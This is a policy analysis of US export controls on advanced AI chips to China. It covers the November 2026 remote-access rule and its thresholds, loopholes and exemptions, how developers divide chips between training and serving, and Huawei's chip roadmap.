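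The terms mention training and inference together when they require a facility that receives the chips to limit the computing services it rents out, "including AI model training and inference", to keep out unauthorised users. One condition, however, treats the products of training differently. If the recipient rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. No similar condition applies to text that a model generates on the same chips, though another developer could use that text as training data.

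The H200 route may matter less now that Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping the chip to China.

### The rule in force since November 2026

All of these limits apply to shipping chips. Chinese companies could also rent controlled chips in other countries, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did in Singapore and Malaysia. The newest rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

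An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to an aggregate of more than 12,000,000 TPP across all the chips involved. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at 758 H100s, and notes that it is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that an earlier rule would have let each customer buy per year without a licence.

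A data centre operator whose chips arrived for a permitted purpose also needs authorisation if it later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve rentals above the threshold.

BIS also maintains that an older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. The new threshold applies to much smaller customers of large data centres. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent about 5,000 before becoming the main user, but it reaches the new threshold at 758.

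Shipments of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use the chips, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

The rule might not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to impose all of it. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

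### The exemption for recommender systems

The threshold doesn't apply if the data centre provides computing power only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Recommender systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video on a social network. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), systems that generate text, images, software or other new content don't qualify for this exemption.

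The exemption depends on what the system does. It allows a company to train and run a recommender, but not to train or run a chatbot. A company such as ByteDance, which recommends videos and also develops language models, would have to use separate computing arrangements for the two.

It isn't clear how long existing arrangements can rely on the exemption. Katten notes that the rule's introduction gives data centres serving recommenders 90 days before they need a licence, which conflicts with the exemption itself.

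### How much inference fits under the threshold?

TPP measures only arithmetic, so chips with the same TPP can have very different memory bandwidth. In the table, the TPP figures for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 come from the National Law Review, and the rest is calculated from the specifications given earlier.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Combined bandwidth (petabytes a second) | Bandwidth relative to H100s |
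|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Chip with the H20's specifications | 2,368 | 5,068 | 20.3 | 8.0 |

Of the chips compared, the B300 has the least memory bandwidth per unit of TPP, because its very fast 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP without adding bandwidth. For the same total TPP, H20s provide eight times as much memory bandwidth as H100s.

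The extra output from that bandwidth depends on the number of users per batch and the number of tokens per user. For Llama 3 70B with 16 users per batch, the earlier replacement ratios imply that 5,068 H20s would decode eight times as much as 758 H100s. With 512 users, the H20s would decode 2.8 times as much at 4,000 tokens per user and about six times as much at 32,000. In pretraining, the H20s would have no advantage, because the two groups have the same arithmetic capacity.

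The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is small for frontier pretraining. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold, to finish in 90 days, and 758 H100s would need more than ten years. But 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, based on the 2.8 million H800-hours it took.

Arithmetic capacity equal to 758 H100s, or about 333 B200s, is more useful for serving than for training. If half of the B200s handled prefill and the other half decoded for about 90 users per chip, the load implied by DeepSeek's live figures, they could generate answers for about 15,000 people at once. That is reasonable for a business service but far too small for a popular chatbot.

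### Do weaker chips count towards it?

The eightfold advantage assumes that memory-rich chips count towards the 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The H20 probably doesn't, because the rule covers the two classes of chip set up in October 2023 and the H20 falls below both. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum of the "advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule leaves out separately sold memory.

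If that reading is right, a data centre outside China could rent any number of H20s to a Chinese developer without reaching the threshold, and only the developer's budget would limit their combined bandwidth. BIS could close this gap without rewriting the rule, because it can inform companies that they need a licence for other specified items. It used the same kind of power against the H20 in April 2025.

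A chip slightly larger than the H20 would count. If a manufacturer put two H20 processors in one package with twice the memory bandwidth, the chip would have a TPP of 4,736 and the same density of 2.9, which would put it in the lighter class. It would take 2,534 of these chips to exceed the threshold, and their combined memory bandwidth would be 20.3 petabytes a second, the same as that of the H20s in the table.

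A limit on aggregate memory bandwidth, like the one BIS set for single chips in January, would remove this advantage. A limit of 2.5 petabytes a second, for example, would allow a data centre to offer only about 630 chips with the H20's specifications. Such a limit would restrict decode the most, so it makes sense only if the government wants to restrict inference as well as training.

### Training and inference in the texts

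BIS never fully enforced the provision that dealt most directly with training. In January 2025, its AI Diffusion Rule put worldwide controls on the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). A company could run unlimited inference on a smaller model without bringing that model under the control. The same framework let approved data-centre operators import chips more easily, under conditions that included one headed "Advanced AI Training" (reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that carries the federal regulations).

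BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May it also issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a customer would use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This also applied to cloud providers abroad. The statement concerned training, but in the accompanying press release BIS warned about both training and inference for Chinese models.

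This narrow restriction didn't cover training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company, so it didn't stop the offshore leasing that Chinese developers relied on.

The November 2026 rule goes much further. Its threshold counts the computing power a company can access and no longer depends on whether the company uses it for training. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS has also removed the control on model weights and the special programme for data-centre operators, and with them two provisions that singled out training.

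The part of the rule about intermediaries still mentions training. According to Katten, the rule applies to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the restriction as covering both training and supplying models. The rule therefore seems to treat a Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s to serve a finished model to a Chinese customer the same as one that rents them to train a new model for that customer.

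BIS's method of counting data centres could nevertheless favour inference. It combines sites only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 750 H100s at each of ten unrelated sites and run a separate service at each, without any site reaching the threshold. A single training run across all ten would probably link them, because the sites would have to exchange updates. But an inference service that sends each user to whichever site has room also balances workloads between sites, so the operator would have to stop doing this, and lose some efficiency, to stay below the threshold.

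### Could the hardware itself separate the two?

In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comment on technical features that would prevent large numbers of chips from working together to train large AI models. Chips with such features might qualify for an exemption. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) proposes a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with any chip outside the group.

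This is attractive in principle because training moves far more data in and out of each server than inference does. If servers of eight H100s were training Llama 3 70B and each could receive only 1 GB a second from outside, pooling gradients would take 280 seconds per step, compared with 0.7 seconds at the 400 GB a second assumed earlier. A cluster of 1,024 H100s needs about 17 seconds to compute each step, so it would spend 94% of its time communicating. By contrast, a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second for its users sends out less than a tenth of a megabyte of text per second.

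But the limit would be hard to set. DeepSeek's serving software needs 128 chips to run efficiently, so limiting sets to eight chips would badly handicap a modern mixture-of-experts service. Larger sets would also be better at training. Developers can also train with slow links between small groups of chips, as they did for Covenant-72B. A networking limit would raise the cost of training and perhaps the number of chips needed, but it wouldn't restrict the chips to inference.

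Another approach is to make the processor itself unsuitable for training. A manufacturer could leave out the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training and keep only the 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic that is often enough for serving. Developers could probably still adapt such a chip for training, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns of inference chips in general. Training's backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass. DeepSeek did much of V3's training at 8 bits, and software can build a 16-bit multiplication out of four 8-bit ones, at about a quarter of the speed.

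The H20 is a milder version of the same idea, since its low arithmetic speed makes training expensive but doesn't prevent it. A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits would be a much stronger barrier to training, because nobody could change those weights. But it also could not run any later model, so few operators would want to buy it while new models appear every few months.

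Current US rules give chip designers little reason to develop inference-only chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the November rule removed two ways of doing so for chips designed by Chinese companies. The National Law Review reports that a Chinese company generally has to become an approved or authorised designer before a foreign factory can make its specialised inference chip. A chip that could only run finished models would still be useful for generating training data.

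## Do the controls hold back development more than deployment?

The November 2026 threshold limits how much computing power a Chinese company can rent, whatever the company does with it. A company that loses chips can train fewer models or serve fewer users, and analysts disagree about which the controls mainly cause.

One view is that development suffers more, because substitute chips are at their worst in pretraining. Somala's case against H20 exports, in ChinaTalk, rests on this view. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes eight to ten of Huawei's Ascends in large training runs but only three to five in inference. These figures come from Cunningham's own model of the chips, not from measurements. In a note quoted by Freedom Bunker, Deutsche Bank's Song found DeepSeek's results on Huawei chips impressive for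 inference, but wrote that large-scale pretraining still needs leading-edge chips overseas.

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, argues nearly the opposite in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many copies or try out many new designs. Similarly, a country short of chips can set aside enough for one important training run, but it needs more chips for serving as its users increase. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also places China's shortage in inference and deployment.

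Heim's argument depends on the size of training runs and on how much computing capacity China has in total. He expects the controls to hurt training more as clusters grow, because a Chinese company might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The text of his commentary puts the US lead in total capacity at roughly ten to one, but its chart shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, or about six to one.

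The third view is that the controls hold back development and deployment together, because developers can move chips between them. IFP comes close to this when it argues against H20 exports on the grounds that chips built for inference can also generate training data and rollouts for reinforcement learning. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also comes close. In it, Ashley Lin and Heim stress that new models result from many experiments, most of which fail. A developer short of chips for its users is then short of chips for experiments too.

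### Dividing chips between training and serving

The allocation model below is an original illustration, not an estimate for any real company. A developer has 100,000 controlled chips and 200,000 substitutes. In serving, each substitute does 0.37 of a controlled chip's work, the ratio of DeepSeek's revenue per hour on the Ascend 950DT to that on its Blackwell rival. In training, each does 0.1, the low end of Cunningham's estimate. All work is in controlled-chip equivalents, so a serving demand of 90,000 is the work 90,000 controlled chips could do.

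The developer should put its substitutes into serving first. Moving a controlled chip from serving to training reduces serving by one unit for each unit of training gained, while getting the same gain from substitutes reduces serving by 3.7 units.

All 200,000 substitutes together can do 74,000 units of serving. If demand D is higher than that, controlled chips have to do the rest. With C controlled chips and S substitutes, the number of controlled chips left for training is

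C + 0.37 × S − D

If demand is 90,000, the developer needs 16,000 controlled chips for serving and has 84,000 left for training. If demand rises to 150,000, it needs 76,000 for serving and has 24,000 left. Demand has then grown by 67% and training capacity has fallen by 71%, although the rules haven't changed.

Now suppose the developer loses 30,000 controlled chips.

| Serving demand | Training capacity before the loss | Training capacity after, if the developer protects serving | Serving capacity after, if the developer protects training |
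|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 103,800 | 73,800 | impossible |
| 90,000 | 84,000 | 54,000 | 22,200 |
| 150,000 | 24,000 | 0, and serving is 6,000 short | 120,000 |

When demand is 60,000, the substitutes can do all the serving, so every controlled chip is already used for training. The loss therefore falls entirely on development, and the developer couldn't restore its training capacity even if it stopped serving users.

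When demand is 90,000, the developer could in principle protect training. It would first move the 16,000 controlled chips that serve users to training, and then need 140,000 substitutes to replace the other 14,000. Its serving capacity would fall by 75%, so almost any company would cut training instead.

The developer has a real choice only when demand is 150,000, because many of its controlled chips are then serving users. Protecting training would cut serving capacity by 20%, while protecting serving would stop training. Most companies would probably cut some of each, as the third view predicts. Heim's view also fits this case if the developer would give up its next model last.

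Extra substitutes can help training, even though they are bad at it, by freeing controlled chips from serving users. Another 10,000 substitutes take over the serving work of 3,700 controlled chips, which can then train. The same 10,000 would add only as much capacity as 1,000 controlled chips if they were used for training directly. The benefit ends once no controlled chips are left in serving, which takes about 43,000 more substitutes with demand of 90,000.

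These results are sensitive to the serving ratio. DeepSeek's Liang has estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip, which would make the ratio 0.25. The substitutes could then do only 50,000 units of serving, and demand of 150,000 units would take up every controlled chip as well.

The model also leaves out some practical complications. If the freed chips are scattered across several data centres, they may be fine for experiments but of little use for a large pretraining run. Demand isn't fixed, since the developer can raise its prices. And chips that serve users during the day may be free for rollouts at night.

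### How many chips does one training run need?

Heim's premise, that one training run needs a limited stock of chips, holds up fairly well for current Chinese models. Cunningham estimates that pretraining Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, on the assumption that it learned from as much text as Meituan's LongCat-2.0. A run of that size would take about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days, or 50,000 of them for 49 days. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips for inference are about six times the smaller number. (50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in around five days.)

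One of Huawei's chairmen said the company had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes (large linked systems) of Ascend 910C chips, according to udn. If each has 384 chips, about 150 supernodes would contain the 57,000 chips needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP under the earlier estimate. But the supernodes belong to internet companies, telecom operators, banks, hospitals and others, so no single developer can use them all.

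Cunningham estimates that LongCat-2.0 may have needed its 50,000 chips for only about 33 days, assuming they were older chips of the Ascend 910B class. Meituan has said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C that many people had guessed.

However, Cunningham estimates that the final training run uses a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, so a developer needs a large cluster for many months. Enough chips for one run might let a developer match a model whose design is already known, but finding a better design takes many more. Heim's two commentaries are therefore compatible, because a chip shortage can slow research for the next flagship model without delaying the current one.

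### Which use gives way?

DeepSeek has complained about its chip supply for years. Lin and Heim report in a RAND commentary that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. McGuire reports that the company complained again in a technical paper in December 2025. Neither complaint, as reported, distinguishes training from serving.

A leaked transcript from July 2026 records DeepSeek's Liang answering investors' questions in private. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Liang had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for training and got 16,000. The transcript is unconfirmed. If it is accurate, DeepSeek wanted Huawei chips for training even though they are much weaker at it, so the supply of Nvidia chips must have been very tight.

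Those 16,000 chips may have been about enough for serving. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the small V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if most went to the larger V4 Pro. Cunningham puts demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. If so, DeepSeek would resemble the developer with demand of 60,000 or 90,000, and losing Nvidia chips would mostly slow its training. But the demand estimate excludes the free chatbot, so DeepSeek may have used some of its Nvidia chips to serve users as well.

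ByteDance seems closer to the developer with demand of 150,000. It bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, to secure computing power for its more than one billion users, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. A company like this could move more controlled chips from serving to training, but doing so could worsen service for more customers.

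The restrictions of November 2026 come closest to a direct test. In the following weeks, Reuters reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing power could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Both reports, which appear in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, concern development.

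This supports the view that training suffers first, but the location of the chips explains part of the effect. Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips abroad largely to train models, so a rule aimed at those chips was likely to disrupt training. A company with plenty of Nvidia chips at home could have made up for the loss by moving some of them from serving to training. Zhipu and Moonshot may have had few to move, or may have preferred to keep their customers.

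Zhipu's delay is also weaker evidence than it appears. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Reuters reported the delay before the end of the month. Ten days without some rented chips can't put a large model far behind schedule, so either the delay had an earlier cause or Zhipu's suppliers had cut it off before the rule took effect. Moonshot's statement is a forecast, and by early December it was still too soon to check it.

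Deployment may suffer later. Mint's *China's AI race* reports that Alibaba's chief executive said the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Reuters' sources also expect Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI to slow. Data centres take a long time to build, so users would notice smaller plans only after some years.

There is less evidence that companies ration their services today. DeepSeek charges more at busy times, which encourages customers to shift their use to quieter hours, but a company would have reason to do this even if it ran short of chips only at its busiest hour. It is also unclear how much serving paying customers reduces the chips available for research, because no Chinese developer seems to have published how it divides its chips between the two.

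Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, to both the export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. McGuire argues instead that Chinese cloud companies spend little because they can't buy the chips.

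For the largest companies, McGuire is probably right. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s by December 2025, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* puts the price at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, so those orders would have cost $60 billion to $80 billion. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so real demand may have been lower. But even half that demand would show that money was not the main obstacle.

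### What H200 sales could have added

A cap set in January 2026 limited sales of the H200 to half the number sold in the United States. Sales up to that cap would have eased the chip shortage considerably. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated the effect on both development and deployment.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the export cap at about 890,000 chips, based on American sales of a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs, AMD's comparable chip. If Chinese companies bought the full 890,000, China's total processing power would rise by over 250% from its projected level for 2026. IAPS expects an even larger gain for inference because of the H200's fast memory. It calculates that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported.

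Other estimates of the cap are similar. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* uses another think tank's figure of 900,000 and projects that the cap will initially grow by about 150,000 a quarter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts the cap at just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips it projected China would make.

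The 250% increase is probably measured against one year's new supply of chips in China. If 890,000 chips add 250%, the starting level is about 356,000 H200s, and IAPS also cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 such chips a year. The starting level is too low to be all the computing power in China, since Heim estimates that the processor dies Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could match about a million H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H200s. Measured against a stock of a million or more, the same sales would add less than 90%, which is still a very large increase.

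Whether H200s would help inference more than training depends on which Chinese chips they are compared with. For the same amount of arithmetic, an H200 has 14% to 18% more memory bandwidth than an Ascend 910C and about 30% to 65% more than a 950PR, but a third to a half less than a 950DT. So the claim that inference would gain more is reasonable for the chips Huawei was making in early 2026, but H200s would add more to training than to inference in a country that mostly used 950DTs.

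The figure of 800 million users works out to 8,000 per chip. Suppose each H200 generates 2,000 tokens a second, roughly what Zuo and colleagues measured for a 910C running DeepSeek's R1. If it kept up that rate around the clock and other chips handled prefill, each user would get about 21,600 tokens a day. That is ample for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, but an AI agent working at the speed of DeepSeek's Ascend service would use it up in less than three minutes.

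These calculations describe what the chips could do, but a buyer might use them differently. McGuire expects Chinese companies would use H200s mainly for training. In the allocation model, too, 30,000 additional controlled chips would add 30,000 units to training if the developer already meets its users' demand. A chip whose specifications favour inference could therefore speed up development more than deployment.

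China got only a small fraction of the permitted number of H200s. By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which relays the Financial Times. Together that is about 2% of the cap. The Chinese government had to approve each purchase, and it wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. But the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was reportedly holding for Chinese customers would need about 625 megawatts, more than all of Hong Kong's data centres can supply.

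### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's Huang argues that restrictions push China to make better chips of its own. If so, the controls slow Chinese developers for a few years and then leave them with a domestic supplier that the United States can't cut off. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, which could still be correct.

Spending has moved toward Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may redirect up to half of it to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times, citing Reuters. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Freedom Bunker reports that JPMorgan forecasts domestic chips will meet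 about 80% of China's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from about 40% in 2025.

More orders don't immediately produce more chips, though. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026 but still expected to fall short of demand, and the chip's price reportedly rose by about 20%. According to udn, some companies that recently ordered the 950DT will have to wait until the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's Eric Xu told reporters the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand. When factories are already full, new orders mainly raise prices and lengthen waits. The extra revenue can pay for new factories, but building them takes years.

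The controls also restrict those factories by covering the machines and memory that chipmakers need. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, doubt that this will stop Chinese production from improving. They cite a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its Ascend production line from 20% to 40%, and note that Dutch and Japanese companies still service their machines in Chinese factories. Controls on equipment and memory therefore work against the boost that Chinese chipmakers get from controls on chips, and the combined effect could help or hurt them.

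In response to this objection, McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, well above most forecasts, they would provide only 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's production that year. This shows that China can't replace Nvidia soon, but not whether Huawei would have grown more slowly without the controls, which is what Huang's argument is about.

Relaxing the controls wouldn't remove much of the demand for Chinese chips, because the Chinese government is evidently willing to protect domestic chipmakers even when American chips are for sale. In November 2025, when the US was willing to license the H20, China reportedly banned foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding. According to James's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or abandon plans to use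 them. China also held back the H200 after the US had approved it. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) likewise concludes that H200 exports would do little to slow China's effort to make its own chips.

But China might not have become so determined to replace Nvidia without the earlier controls. If those controls did accelerate Chinese chipmaking, much of that effect has probably already happened, and lifting them now wouldn't reverse it.

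### Domestic chips replace Nvidia in serving first

Substitution is already well advanced in serving. Huawei began deploying the Ascend 950DT at scale in August 2026, and DeepSeek was serving users on it by December. Huawei's own supernodes, which use the same chip and are intended mainly for training, were still in testing. Huawei expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to udn. Developers would then still have to adapt their training software and complete a long run, so the first large models trained on these systems might not appear until late 2027 or 2028.

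Song expects DeepSeek's published serving code to save other companies from repeating the same engineering work. The code is much less useful for training.

For now, substituting domestic chips probably speeds up Chinese AI development mainly by freeing Nvidia chips from serving models. Once companies have no more Nvidia chips to free, progress depends on how well domestic chips can train models.

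Huawei's plans suggest that the gap between the two uses will last. The table compares the chips on its roadmap with Nvidia's R200, due at the end of 2026, using specifications from Tom's Hardware.

| Huawei chip | Planned release | 8-bit arithmetic, relative to the R200 | Memory bandwidth, relative to the R200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 6% | 21% |
| Ascend 960DT | 2027 | 11% | 50% |
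| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 21% | 75% |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 41% | 200% |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, its 2029 chip will have more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's R200 but less than half the arithmetic speed. Nvidia will have newer chips by then, so the real gaps will be larger. The figures for the Ascend 980 are also preliminary, and they assume that Huawei can get enough very fast memory. Huawei has designed its own, but Goldman Sachs' sales desk, which Freedom Bunker quotes, considers both the share of usable memory chips and mass production unproven. A shortage would delay both inference and training chips.
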